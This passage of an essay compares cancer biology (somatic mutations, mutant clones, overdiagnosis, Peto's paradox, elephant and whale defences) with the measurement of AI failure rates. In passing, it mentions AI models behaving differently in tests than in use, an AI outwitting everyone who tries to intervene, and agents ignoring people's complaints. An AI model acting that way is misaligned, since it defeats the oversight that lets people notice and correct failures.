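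Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026), in *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, move even further from counting mutations. Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, studies the electrical signals that cells use to build and repair bodies. Neighbouring cells exchange these signals through small channels called gap junctions. According to the preprint, a network of connected cells can store a target shape, such as a limb's, that no single cell contains. An axolotl that loses a leg regrows exactly what is missing and then stops.

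On this view, cancer begins when a cell loses contact with the network. It no longer receives the signals for when to stop growing, and it goes back to dividing, moving about and feeding like a single-celled organism. Lyons and colleagues describe this using the "cognitive light cone", the size of the largest goal that a system can pursue. They write that cancer cells are not more selfish than normal ones and "just have smaller selves". A healthy cell helps maintain a whole organ, whereas a cancer cell maintains only itself.

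They cite three kinds of evidence. Cells lose their electrical connections early in tumour development. Physical barriers that block communication between cells can promote tumours even without a prior genetic change. Researchers, including Levin, have prevented or reversed tumours in experiments by changing the electrical state of cells. These experiments are the most persuasive evidence, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

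The standard account can explain much of this. Lyons and colleagues say that cancer-causing genes can disconnect a cell, so a lost connection may often be one of the steps by which a mutation leads to cancer. The effect of inherited mutations is also hard to explain if mutation plays only a minor role. In Tomasetti and Vogelstein's data, people with familial adenomatous polyposis have a 100 percent lifetime risk of colorectal cancer, compared with 4.8 percent for the general population, though both groups have the same number of stem-cell divisions. The barrier experiments show that mutations needn't come first, but they don't show how often human cancers start without them.

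The preprint draws its lesson for AI from economics. An externality is a cost that one party imposes on another without agreement, such as the noise of a neighbour's parties. Lyons and colleagues argue that economists have never defined the idea properly. If the parties are worth $10 to Alice and cost Bob $20 in lost sleep, a rational Bob would pay her perhaps $15 to stop. If the numbers were reversed, he would choose to put up with the noise. Either way, he would have chosen the outcome. They propose instead that an externality is an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cognitive light cone, so the agent can't manage it. On this definition, AI alignment means widening these light cones until people and AI systems each take account of what matters to the other.

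They suggest that markets could help, because prices already work for people somewhat as electrical signals do for cells. When a shopper replaces a mouldy loaf of bread, the price rises slightly and other people buy a little less, responding to a problem they know nothing about. A cell responds in the same way to a neighbour's distress, because it can't distinguish its neighbour's signals from its own.

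The analogy to AI is weak on that last detail. A capable AI agent can usually tell a person's complaint from a change in its own situation, so it could receive the signal and ignore it. A price would influence the agent only if it cared about the money and couldn't avoid paying. Keeping AI systems in contact with people may be necessary for alignment, but the cell's example doesn't show that it would be sufficient.

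The preprint does suggest a useful way to count trials, though. If disconnection is the cause, we would count how often a cell loses contact, or how long it spends cut off. Similarly, the hours an AI agent runs without anybody checking on it might be a better measure of its risk than the number of steps it takes.

### Padding an AI's safety record

An AI developer can choose a denominator much more freely than a biologist can. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an agent may write hundreds of them before it takes an action such as opening a file. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks in a month, taking a thousand actions per task and writing five hundred tokens per action. Suppose one action in ten thousand could do serious harm if it went wrong, and ten of these actions do cause serious harm.

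| Trial | Trials in the month | Rate of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 500 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Action | 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Task | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Action that could do serious harm | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

All four rates describe the same ten accidents. If the next model wrote ten times as much before each action, the rate per token would fall to one in 500 billion, but there would still be ten accidents a month. This is the same effect as in the seventeenth round of doubling.

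A fairer count depends on which of an agent's actions resemble stem-cell divisions. A mistake in a conversation that the system then deletes will often disappear with it, like a mutation in a blood cell. A mistake that the agent saves to its long-term memory, or writes into the instructions for other agents, can affect everything that comes later. The count should also include any action that could do lasting damage outside the system, however short-lived the agent, because an agent can delete a company's records in its last second, whereas a blood cell near the end of its life can do very little damage.

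Even with the right denominator, an estimate can be wrong if the risk per trial changes with time. Someone who recorded the cancers in Calabrese and Shibata's model colon up to age twenty, and assumed a constant rate per stem-cell division, would predict a risk of about 0.001 percent by age eighty, roughly a thousandth of what the equation gives. The risk from an AI agent that keeps its memory and gains new permissions over the years might change in a similar way if a disaster requires several failures and each one persists. A first year without a disaster would then be weak evidence about the tenth, no matter how many billions of actions the agent took.

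## What counts as a failure: a mutant cell, a hidden tumour, a diagnosis or a death

The choice of what to count as a failure changes a cancer rate as much as the choice of trial does. Neither the 39 percent lifetime risk, which counts diagnoses, nor Weinberg's per-division rate, which counts deaths, includes mutant cells that never form a tumour. From the mildest outcome to the worst, the numbers look like this:

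| Outcome | How common it is |
|---|---|
| A cell acquires a mutation | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ times in a lifetime |
| A clone with a driver mutation grows in healthy tissue | Practically everyone by middle age |
| A tumour goes unnoticed until death | Prostate: 59% of men of eighty and over; thyroid: about 11% of people |
| A doctor diagnoses a cancer | 39% of Americans |
| A cancer kills | 17% of Americans |

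People can argue that alignment is hard or easy by choosing a different row of the table, since everyone has failed by the definition at the top and fewer than one person in five has by the one at the bottom. The optimist's rate, failures per cell division, is tiny for almost any row. There is one death per 6 × 10¹⁶ divisions, and one hidden tumour in every person would be one per 10¹⁶. Even a million driver-carrying clones in one body would be one per ten billion divisions.

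### Mutations

*A Tumor Surveillance Model* (Jeon, Johnson and Lee, 2012) estimated that a body collects more than 10¹³ mutations in a lifetime, assuming 0.16 mutations per division and only 10¹⁴ divisions. With 10¹⁶ divisions, the same rate gives 1.6 × 10¹⁵ mutations, and the textbook rate of about six per division gives 6 × 10¹⁶. A review, *Somatic mutations and clonal evolution in normal tissues and cancer development* (Yoshida, 2026), reports an intermediate rate of roughly one mutation per division after the embryo's first.

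Mutations build up in long-lived lines of cells. According to Yoshida, a colon cell gains about 44 a year, or about 2,600 by age sixty. Nerve cells gain about 17 a year without dividing. *The Impact of Environmental and Endogenous Damage on Somatic Mutation Load* found at least 600 mutations in each fibroblast, a type of connective-tissue cell, which adds up to hundreds of trillions of mutations across the skin.

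If we counted all these mutations as failures, even the harmless ones, practically every cell in an adult would be misaligned, and the term would be uninformative.

### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

Driver mutations are a more serious candidate. Until about a decade ago, researchers mostly studied them in tumours. In *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations* (2015), Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues looked for them in healthy eyelid skin that surgeons had removed from four people aged 55 to 73 to correct drooping lids. They cut out 234 pieces, each a few square millimetres at most, and sequenced 74 cancer genes in each.

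The team distinguished driver mutations from harmless ones by comparing the number of mutations that alter a gene's protein with the number that are silent, meaning they leave the protein unchanged. If a gene's mutations had no effect on growth, the two kinds would appear in the proportions that chance predicts. An excess of protein-altering mutations means that the clones carrying them were more likely to grow large enough to detect.

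Six genes showed such an excess. Between 18 and 32 percent of the skin cells carried a driver mutation, with about 140 of these mutations per square centimetre, but the skin looked and worked normally. The sample was only four people, but *A clinically annotated post-mortem approach to study multi-organ somatic mutational clonality* found similar shares of cells with mutations in two of the main genes, *NOTCH1* and *TP53*, in skin from donated bodies.

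Eyelids might be a special case because they get a lot of sun. *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues, 2018) examines 844 samples from the oesophagus, which gets none, taken from nine organ donors aged 20 to 75. The cells had about a tenth as many mutations as skin cells, but driver mutations were more common than in skin. In the middle-aged and older donors, 12 to 80 percent of cells had a mutation in *NOTCH1*, compared with 1 to 6 percent in the three donors under forty.

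In a much larger study, *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025) analysed cheek swabs that 1,042 volunteers had taken themselves and sent in by post. Older methods miss a mutation unless at least about one cell in a hundred carries it, but the new method reads both strands of single DNA molecules, so it can detect a mutation in a single cell. The team found about 62,000 driver mutations, and in older people 10 to 20 percent of the cells carried one.

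Such clones are much rarer in some organs. Yoshida estimates that only about 1 percent of cells in the normal colon carry a driver mutation, because a mutant clone there can rarely spread beyond its own crypt. Even so, *Clonal biases dictate availability of colonic cancer driver mutations for transformation* found 243 clones with driver mutations in four genes, after examining nearly eighty times as many crypts as earlier work.

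If a clone carrying a driver mutation counts as misaligned, practically everyone is partly misaligned by middle age. Since people stay alive without every cell behaving normally, something must stop most of these clones from developing further.

Schenck, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Homeostasis limits keratinocyte evolution*, questioned how many of the clones are cheating. In their computer model of the skin, many mutations didn't affect how cells behaved, and their clones were large only because they had arisen early in life. This is a good reason not to treat every large clone as the product of a driver mutation. But early origin doesn't easily explain the excess of protein-altering mutations, since silent mutations can be just as old. In the oesophagus, more than 98 percent of the 2,055 mutations found in the coding part of *NOTCH1* altered the protein.

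### Contained clones and waiting clones

All these clones support either an optimistic reading, that containment is strong, or an alarming one, that there is a large stock of potential cancers.

The size of the clones supports the optimist. In the skin, clones with a *TP53* mutation covered 0.33 square millimetres on average, only about twice as much as clones with silent mutations. Martincorena and colleagues concluded that the growth of driver clones must slow down early, perhaps because the surrounding cells confine them. In the mouth, Lawson and colleagues found that the share of mutant cells rises steadily with age, but mainly because new small clones keep appearing. The largest clone in each person grows slowly or stops growing.

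Martincorena (2019) points out in *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* that a clone's chance of collecting several driver mutations rises steeply with its size, so small clones are much safer than large ones. He adds that the mutant clones don't contradict the standard account of cancer, because most cells in these tissues carry one driver mutation or none.

The average normal skin cell had 0.27 driver mutations in the genes examined, and the average squamous cell skin cancer had 2.7. If driver mutations landed on cells at random, about one normal cell in 370 would have three or more, roughly as many as a typical tumour. Squamous cell cancers are far rarer than that, so the number of driver mutations in these genes can't be the only difference between a healthy cell and a cancerous one. Martincorena suggests that the other change needed may often be damage to whole chromosomes,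 which is common in cancers and rare in normal cells.

The evidence from blood is more alarming. Lawson and colleagues found that mutant clones in blood grow almost exponentially with age. Yoshida writes that sensitive tests detect such clones in nearly everyone over 75, and estimates that 0.5 to 1 percent of people with detectable clones develop a blood cancer each year. At a constant rate, that adds up to between 10 and 18 percent over twenty years. Most people with these clones would still escape blood cancer, but the risk is too high to call the clones contained.

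Cancer can also take decades to develop. In one group of blood cancers, an average of about thirty years passes between the first driver mutation and the disease. Some breast cancers begin with a chromosome change that occurs between early puberty and late adolescence, and several separate tumours can grow from the same non-cancerous clone.

So each reading is right about some tissues, but we can't learn which from a count made at one moment. A clone that has stopped growing looks the same in a single biopsy as one that is growing slowly. Researchers could see that clones behave differently in the mouth and the blood only by comparing people of different ages or following the same people for years. A list of known flaws in an AI system has the same limitation. Recording whether each flaw gets worse as the system gains memory, permissions or copies would be more informative.

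### Which clones become cancers

A mutation that helps a clone spread doesn't necessarily make it more likely to become cancerous. One way to find out is to compare how common the mutation is in normal cells and in cancers of the same tissue:

| Tissue | Mutated gene | Normal cells, mostly in older people | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | *TP53* | 3% | 69% |
| Oesophagus | *TP53* | 5–10% | over 90% |
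| Skin | *NOTCH1* | about 20% | 60% |
| Mouth | *NOTCH1* | 10% | 16% |
| Oesophagus | *NOTCH1* | 30–80% | about 10% |

(The figures for mouth cancers include other cancers of the head and neck.)

If the cancers had these mutations from the start, a mouth cell with a *TP53* mutation would be roughly 70 times as likely as other mouth cells to become cancerous, and an oesophagus cell with a *NOTCH1* mutation would be 4 to 36 times less likely than other oesophagus cells. These estimates are rough, because the cancers and the normal samples came from different people and a tumour can pick up mutations after it has started, but the difference between the two genes is still too large to ignore.

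Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023) reported from experiments in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* that Notch1 mutations help clones spread through the normal oesophagus but impair tumour growth. Yoshida concludes from work in mice that the mutant clones may help suppress cancer.

They may also do so by taking up space. Martincorena points out that clones with different chances of becoming cancerous compete for the same space, so a *NOTCH1* clone in the oesophagus leaves less room for a *TP53* clone. He suggests that doctors might one day protect people by helping the more benign clones outcompete the others.

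Something like this may already happen in the lungs. Yoshida reports that after people stop smoking, cells with few tobacco-related mutations become more common in the lining of their airways, although it isn't clear how. In the inflamed bowel, clones spread when they have mutations that protect them from the inflammation, yet those mutations are relatively rare in the cancers that arise there.

This is a reason not to treat every mutant clone as a step towards cancer. An oesophagus that is 80 percent *NOTCH1*-mutant could be safer than one with far fewer mutant cells, if more of those cells have *TP53* mutations. But *NOTCH1* clones may still harm the body. They are three times as common in skin cancers as in normal skin, and mutant clones of any kind might contribute to ageing by making tissues work less well.

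Trying to eliminate every mutant cell would also be a mistake. Martincorena and colleagues imagine a drug that kills all cells with an inactivated *NOTCH1* gene. It might treat 60 percent of squamous cell skin cancers, but it would also have killed about a fifth of the normal skin cells in their study. A developer who shut down every AI system with any flaw would have a similar problem, and might remove systems that were helping to restrain worse ones.

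### Tumours that nobody noticed

Pathologists can find out how many people have an undetected tumour by examining the organs of people who died of something else. Twenty-nine studies published between 1948 and 2013 examined the prostates of men who were not known to have prostate cancer. Together they suggest that about 5 percent of men under thirty and 59 percent of men aged eighty and over have a prostate tumour. An American man's risk of dying of prostate cancer is only about 3 percent.

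Small thyroid tumours are also common. LeClair, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Gender Inequity in Thyroid Cancer Diagnosis*, pooled 2,302 autopsies from twelve groups in which pathologists had examined the whole gland. They found hidden cancers in 14 percent of women and 11 percent of men. The rate for men ranged from 3.5 percent in one American group to 43 percent in Finland, so the averages are uncertain.

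*Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* describes a review of 2,363 autopsies that found invasive breast cancer in 1.5 percent and in situ breast cancer in 4.5 percent. Adjusting for less thorough examinations raises the in situ figure to 8.9 percent.

If prostate and thyroid tumours occur independently, about 63 percent of men aged eighty and over have at least one of the two. The body may have held these tumours in check for life, but some of the men presumably died before a slow tumour had time to hurt them. Autopsies of this kind also leave out people whose tumours had already led to a diagnosis or killed them, so they would make tumours look fairly harmless even if many were not.

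A tumour found by accident can be dangerous. Surgeons sometimes discover prostate cancer while operating on an enlargement they assumed was benign. Andrèn, Garmo and colleagues (2008) found in *Incidence and mortality of incidental prostate cancer* that 26.6 percent of men in Sweden with such a cancer died of it. These men had symptoms that led to surgery, so they aren't typical of all men with hidden tumours. But Kimura, Sato and colleagues (2021) report in *Global Trends of Latent Prostate Cancer in Autopsy Studies* that a significant proportion of the hidden cancers found at autopsy were of high grade and stage.

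### How looking harder raises the lifetime risk

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm. The diagnosis is correct in that the cells are cancerous, but the patient gains nothing from it and may suffer from the treatment, which for prostate cancer can cause incontinence and impotence.

Thyroid cancer shows how large the effect can be. American doctors began using ultrasound and needle biopsies to examine thyroid lumps in the late 1970s and early 1980s. From the early 1990s the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses more than tripled, with no fall in deaths. Furuya-Kanamori, Bell and colleagues looked for a matching rise in 12,834 autopsies (*Prevalence of Differentiated Thyroid Cancer in Autopsy Studies Over Six Decades*, 2016). Pathologists found cancer in 11.2 percent of people when they examined the whole gland, and in 4.1 percent when they examined only part of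 it. After allowing for this difference, the team found that the share of people with a hidden thyroid cancer had stayed flat since 1970.

The difference between the sexes points to the same cause. American women are diagnosed with small thyroid cancers more than four times as often as men, yet they are about equally likely to have a hidden one at autopsy and equally likely to die of the disease. LeClair and colleagues think that doctors look for it more often in women, partly because they are taught that women get it more often. They also note that deaths have risen among patients whose disease was already advanced at diagnosis, which is a reason to suspect some real increase. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review, considers obesity and environmental exposures as possible causes.

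Overdiagnosis raises the lifetime risk of a diagnosis and makes treatment look better than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 340 out of a thousand people are diagnosed with a harmful cancer and 170 die of it. If a new scan finds harmless tumours in another 50 people, the lifetime risk rises from 34 to 39 percent. The share of patients who die falls from 50 to 44 percent, even though the same 170 people die. Nobody knows exactly how much of the real 39 percent is overdiagnosis, because doctors can't tell which of the tumours they removed would have stayed harmless.

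Cancer rates also depend on which growths are called cancer. Some doctors want to stop using the word for the least dangerous ones, and *Low‐risk prostate lesions* reviews the evidence for doing so in the prostate. If statisticians followed such a change, men's reported lifetime risk would drop immediately. Renaming in situ breast cancers would not change the 39 percent figure, which already excludes them.

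Counts of AI failures can rise for the same reasons. A developer who spends twice as much time looking for flaws will probably find more of them, even if the new model is no worse than the old one. The thyroid researchers avoided this problem by counting deaths and by comparing equally thorough autopsies. A developer could run one fixed set of tests on every model, though this works only if models behave the same way in tests as in use.

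### Deaths and outside help

If we count only deaths, the failure rate falls to a little under half the diagnosis rate. The lower rate supports a more optimistic view of alignment, but the body's defences are only part of the reason for it. Surgery, radiotherapy and drugs cure many people whose own defences have failed. Five-year survival has risen a great deal since the mid-1970s. Evolution can't have improved human cells that much in fifty years, so the gain must come from better treatment, earlier diagnosis and overdiagnosis.

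To judge how well the body's own system works, we would need the death rate without treatment. That rate must be higher than 17 percent, and it is probably lower than 39 percent, since some diagnosed cancers are harmless and some patients would die of another illness first. The evidence here doesn't narrow the range further.

Medicine is arguably also a product of cooperating cells, because doctors' brains are made of them. But those brains are in other people's bodies, which the patient's tumour hasn't reached. Doctors can also plan ahead, which a tumour can't do, so it can't prepare for an operation.

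The 17 percent is therefore a fair comparison for an AI system only if somebody outside the system can notice a failure and stop it. Most AI agents that work for a company today meet this condition, since the company can usually shut them down and repair the damage. An AI that could outwit everyone who tried to intervene is better compared to a patient whom no doctor can treat.

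## Whether cancer rates show a limit or only what selection required

A lifetime cancer risk of four in ten might be the lowest that evolution could achieve in humans, or it might just be low enough for people to have children and raise them. The alarmed reading is right only if the risk could not have been lower, because only then would it be a warning to engineers. If it was just low enough, it shows only how much reliability our ancestors needed, which fits the hopeful reading. Other animals offer a test, since some have far more cells than people and live much longer.

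### Peto's paradox

In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto noted that a human has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives about 30 times as long, yet doesn't get vastly more cancer. If every cell were equally likely to turn cancerous in any given year, a human life would produce about 30,000 times as many cancers as a mouse's life. The lifetime risk couldn't rise that much, because at least a third of mice get cancer (Wensink 2016, *Size, longevity and cancer*) and no risk can exceed 100 percent, but practically every child would have cancer. Peto's paradox is the mismatch between this prediction and the cancer rates of real animals.

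Now take an imaginary animal that has 1,000 times as many cells as a human and lives twice as long. If its cells divide as often as ours, its lifetime total is

10¹⁶ × 1,000 × 2 = 2 × 10¹⁹ divisions

At the human rate of 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ per division, the animal would develop about 1,020 cancers over its lifetime, or one every eight weeks. To have the same 40 percent lifetime risk as a human, it would need a per-division rate 2,000 times lower, about one cancer in 4 × 10¹⁹ divisions.

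Even the factor of 2,000 understates how much better its defences would have to be, because the risk per division grows with age. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, gives Peto's approximation for the risk a species would face without any special protection:

K ≈ D × t⁶

Here *D* is body size and *t* is lifespan. As in the colon equation, doubling the lifespan multiplies the risk by about 64, so the imaginary animal has to offset a risk 64,000 times the human one.

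A small change in each cell can cancel the whole factor of 64,000. If a cancer needs six mutations, a mutation rate 6.3 times lower would be enough, because the reduction applies to each of the six. Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants*, did a similar calculation for an elephant, which has about 100 times the cell mass of a human. Using Calabrese and Shibata's model, they found that a mutation rate 2.17 times lower would offset that difference.

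These results depend on how many mutations a cancer needs. If it needs three instead of six, the elephant's mutation rate would have to be 4.6 times lower. Wensink makes a similar objection to another team's estimate of this kind, calling it an artefact of the values the team chose.

A large animal could also have cells that need more mutations to become cancerous. Wensink considered an animal with a million cells at risk. Making it ten times bigger cut its expected time without cancer to 0.62 of its original length, while raising the number of mutations needed from five to six multiplied that time by 1.63. Requiring one more mutation therefore roughly offset a tenfold increase in size.

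Wensink doesn't think there is a paradox. Large, long-lived animals exist only because their cells resist cancer, so there is no reason to expect them to get more of it. The cancer researcher Joshua Schiffman made the same point in The Scientist's *Explaining Elephants' Cancer Resistance*, saying that large animals ought to be dropping dead of cancer, "but they don't or they'd go extinct". This is a fair objection to the word "paradox", but the question of limits depends on whether the resistance exists, not on whether we find it surprising.

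### What zoo records show

Cancer is hard to count in wild animals. As Kokko and Hochberg explain, a tumour that slows an animal down makes it easier prey, and its death is then attributed to predation. Researchers have therefore relied on necropsies (animal post-mortems), mostly of zoo animals.

Abegglen and colleagues compared 36 mammal species, from a 51-gram striped grass mouse to the elephant, using fourteen years of San Diego Zoo records and a separate database of 644 elephant deaths. Cancer deaths didn't rise with body size or lifespan. About 4.8 percent of the elephants died of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 percent of people. For some of the other species they had only ten necropsies, so a single tumour could change that species' rate a lot.

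*Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger sample of 110,148 adult zoo mammals from 191 species, with post-mortem records for 11,840 of them. Species with twice the body weight had a 3 percent lower risk of dying of cancer, and species with twice the life expectancy had a 25 percent higher risk. Neither difference was statistically significant. Under Peto's formula, the risk would double in the first case and rise 64-fold in the second.

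More recent work has found that larger species do get somewhat more cancer. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025) used 16,049 necropsies from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. Malignancies were more common in heavier species, but only after the researchers adjusted for length of pregnancy, because species with long pregnancies get less cancer. The median species had a malignancy in 3.2 percent of necropsies, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's summary, *Bigger, Heavier Animals May Get More Cancer Than Others*.

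Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, reanalysed these records for 263 species. They modelled the number of malignancies in each species directly, because percentages from small samples can hide a trend. Larger species had more cancer among amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. But birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly had less cancer than expected for their present size. The Asian elephant has the malignancy rate they would expect in an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger.

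Members of the team that had collected the records replied in *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025). They argued that Peto never said cancer was unrelated to size, only that it doesn't rise by the many orders of magnitude that the number of cells would suggest, and that a modest rise is consistent with this. They also criticised the measure of how fast body size had evolved, because it treats a lineage that shrank quickly the same as one that grew quickly.

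The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Lynch concludes that the paradox is false in the strict sense, but that large animals still get less cancer than expected for their size. Lynch also notes that researchers have data for only about 1.3 percent of vertebrate species, and that most of the data come from zoos.

The elephant figure is also uncertain. Half of the 644 elephants died by the age of 25, which is young for an animal that can live to 65. Among the 43 that reached 56, about 7 percent died of cancer, with a margin of error that extends to 15 percent. Compton and colleagues cite studies that put the rate of malignancies in Asian elephants anywhere from 0.4 to 14.6 percent. But even if elephants died of cancer as often as people do, each elephant cell would be about a hundred times less likely than a human cell to cause a fatal cancer, so the human per-cell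 rate is not the lowest that animal cells can reach.

Selection may still be unable to eliminate cancer. Vincze and colleagues found at least one cancer death in almost every species with more than 82 post-mortem records. The exceptions were the blackbuck, an antelope, with none in 196 animals, and the Patagonian mara, a large rodent, with none in 213. If the true rate in blackbucks were 1.5 percent, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of finding no cancer among 196 of them. So the records support the hope that selection can make cancer rare, but not the claim that it can eliminate cancer.

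### Elephants and whales

The best-known explanation for the elephant's resistance involves TP53, a gene that can make a damaged cell kill itself. Humans have one copy in each set of chromosomes, and African elephants have at least 20. Nineteen of the elephant copies are later duplicates, and Abegglen and colleagues found signs that elephant cells use them.

The team exposed white blood cells to radiation and measured how many killed themselves within 18 hours:

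| Source of the cells | Copies of TP53, counting both sets of chromosomes | Cells that killed themselves because of the radiation |
|---|---|---|
| People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome | 1 working copy | 2.7% |
| Healthy people | 2 | 7.2% |
| African elephant | 40 | 14.6% |

The elephant cells had no more DNA damage than the human ones, so they seem to have been quicker to die after the same amount of damage. All the elephant cells in this comparison came from one animal, and the experiment didn't test whether the extra copies prevent tumours in a living elephant.

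TP53 probably isn't the whole explanation. *Pervasive duplication of tumor suppressors in Afrotherians* traces the elephant's defences through its ancestors and relatives, including manatees, hyraxes and aardvarks. It estimates that cells became about 230 times less prone to cancer in the lineage that led to elephants and manatees, then about nine times less prone again on a later branch that led to elephants. The researchers inferred these figures from body sizes and lifespans, assuming that overall cancer rates stayed fairly stable, so the figures estimate how much protection the animals needed rather than measuring how much they had.

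The bowhead whale is close to the imaginary animal in the calculation above. According to *Evidence for improved DNA repair in the long-lived bowhead whale* (2025), it can weigh over 80,000 kilograms and live for more than 200 years. The Institute of Cancer Research's *Lives without cancer* (2015) first questions how anyone knows that whales don't get cancer, but concludes that the paradox is probably real. The whale's lifespan is also good evidence, because an animal that started a cancer every eight weeks would not live for two centuries.

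Bowheads don't have the elephant's extra copies of TP53. Connective-tissue cells from the whale turned cancerous after fewer mutations than the same kind of human cell, the opposite of what the researchers expected, as Paniagua and Joyce (2026) explain in their commentary on the study, *Insights into a long life without cancer*. But the whale cells were better at repairing broken DNA, and whale tumours contained fewer mutations than human or mouse tumours. The whale seems to have fewer safeguards against cells that have already mutated and to rely more on preventing mutations.

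Part of the difference comes from a protein called CIRBP, which cells make more of in the cold. Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that the rate of DNA repair doubled when the scientists put the whale's CIRBP gene into human cells. Fruit flies with the gene lived longer. One limitation, mentioned in Nature Asia's summary, is that most cancers begin in the cells that line organs, not in connective tissue.

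So elephants appear to kill damaged cells readily, while bowheads repair them well. Tollis, Boddy and Maley (2017), in *Peto's Paradox*, describe another method in blind mole rats, in which cells that multiply too much die in large numbers along with their neighbours. Large bodies evolved separately in 10 of the 11 orders of placental mammals, so Tollis and colleagues expect many more solutions to exist. This is better evidence for the hopeful reading than the elephant alone would be, because one species could have become resistant by luck, but it is unlikely that so many lineages did.

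### Why don't people have the same protection?

If evolution could protect whales this well, it presumably could have protected people better than it did. One reason it didn't is that defences use energy and interfere with other vital functions, as *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* describes. Tollis and colleagues report that mice engineered to make too much of one form of the TP53 protein got less cancer but aged early. Other mice, with extra copies of the normal gene under its usual controls, got less cancer without ageing early. The drawbacks may therefore depend on the design of the defence, although some might not show up in laboratory mice, which don't have to find food or escape predators.

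The benefit of a defence also depends on what else is likely to kill the animal. In one example from Kokko and Hochberg's model, an animal would live ten years on average if it never got cancer. With cancer, a large animal lives 7.8 years on average, so perfect protection could add 2.2 years. An animal a tenth of the size lives 9.2 years and could gain only 0.8. A defence with drawbacks is therefore more likely to evolve in the larger animal. A wild mouse will probably die within a year or two, so it gains very little from protection against a cancer that takes three years to develop.

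In people, the important fact is how late most cancers come. These are the current American figures from the American Cancer Society's *Probability (%) of Developing Invasive Cancer During Selected Age Intervals by Sex* (2026):

| Age | Men diagnosed | Women diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Birth to 49 | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| 50 to 64 | 11.3% | 10.8% |
| 65 to 84 | 31.4% | 24.3% |
| 85 and older | 18.6% | 14.1% |
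| Whole life | 39.2% | 38.7% |

(Each row covers people who reach that age without having had cancer, so the rows don't add up to the lifetime risk.)

Only about one man in 29 and one woman in 17 gets a cancer diagnosis before fifty. Breast cancer accounts for much of the difference. Most people have had all their children by fifty, so a gene that causes cancer at seventy can spread almost as easily as one that doesn't.

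Suppose a mutation halved the risk of cancer at every age. At today's American rates, it would cut the lifetime risk from 39 to about 22 percent, but it would spare only about 2.4 percent of people a cancer before fifty. Even if all of them would otherwise have died childless, natural selection would eliminate the mutation if it also reduced the number of children people have by 3 percent. This calculation leaves out the help older people give their children and grandchildren, which makes selection after fifty somewhat stronger than the calculation implies.

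Animals that keep breeding in old age support this explanation. The Institute of Cancer Research notes that large whales reproduce for most of their long lives, while people live for decades after they stop. Females of some long-lived rockfish species produce more eggs as they age, and Paniagua and Joyce report that selection has favoured DNA-repair genes in these species. *Molecular evolution of animal aging* describes a comparison of 20 rodent species with maximum lifespans from 3 to over 40 years, in which the longer-lived species repaired broken DNA better.

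The human lifetime cancer risk could be lower than four in ten, even with the bodies people have now. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* estimates that at least 40 percent of new cancers in American adults are potentially avoidable. Smoking accounts for 19 percent, excess weight for 8 percent and alcohol for 5 percent. Without the avoidable cases, the lifetime risk would fall to roughly 26 percent.

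### What sets the rate per division

Natural selection acts on how many descendants an animal leaves, so it affects the cancer rate per cell division only indirectly. If cancer kills too many animals before they breed, those with better defences leave more young, and the rate per division falls. Once early cancer is rare enough that other dangers matter more, selection does little to lower the rate further.

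The result depends heavily on the size of the body. If three animals all have a 40 percent lifetime risk, and their cells divide equally often, these are the rates they need:

| Animal | Cell divisions in a life | Cancers per division |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 3 × 10¹¹ | 1 in 6.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Human | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Imaginary animal, 1,000 times our cells and twice our lifespan | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁹ |

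Human cells are 30,000 times more reliable than mouse cells, but humans are no safer from cancer than mice. The tiny cancer rate per cell division that the optimist cites is therefore a by-product of selection for surviving long enough to have children. A body with 30 trillion cells needs a very low rate to do that, and a body with fewer cells could manage with a higher one.

The lifetime figure is also a by-product, but for a different reason. Selection mostly limits the cancers that come early. How many come later depends on how long people live, and so partly on what else might kill them. Wensink points out that if nothing else killed an animal, its lifetime risk of cancer would be 100 percent. If a country cured heart disease, its lifetime cancer risk would rise, even though nobody's cells had become worse at preventing cancer. Natural selection put little pressure on most of that risk,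 so we can't treat four in ten as the best evolution could do at preventing cancer, as the alarmed reading requires.

### Does reliability follow demand?

The studies of elephants and whales suggest a hopeful lesson for AI, though any lesson from animals is an extrapolation. When animals needed cells that were hundreds or thousands of times less prone to cancer, such cells evolved, repeatedly and in different ways. A modest improvement in each cell was enough, because several things had to go wrong before it became cancerous. An AI system's failure rate might likewise mostly reflect what its developers and customers have insisted on, and a company that needed a much lower rate might be able to achieve it.

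Growth alone doesn't improve a system's defences, however. Within a species, larger individuals get more cancer. Taller people get more than shorter people, and big dogs get more than small ones. They have more cells but essentially the same defences. A company that goes from a thousand copies of an AI agent to a million is like the taller person, because it has a thousand times as many chances of failure and each copy is as likely to fail as before. To be like the elephant, it would have to redesign the agent or its safeguards.

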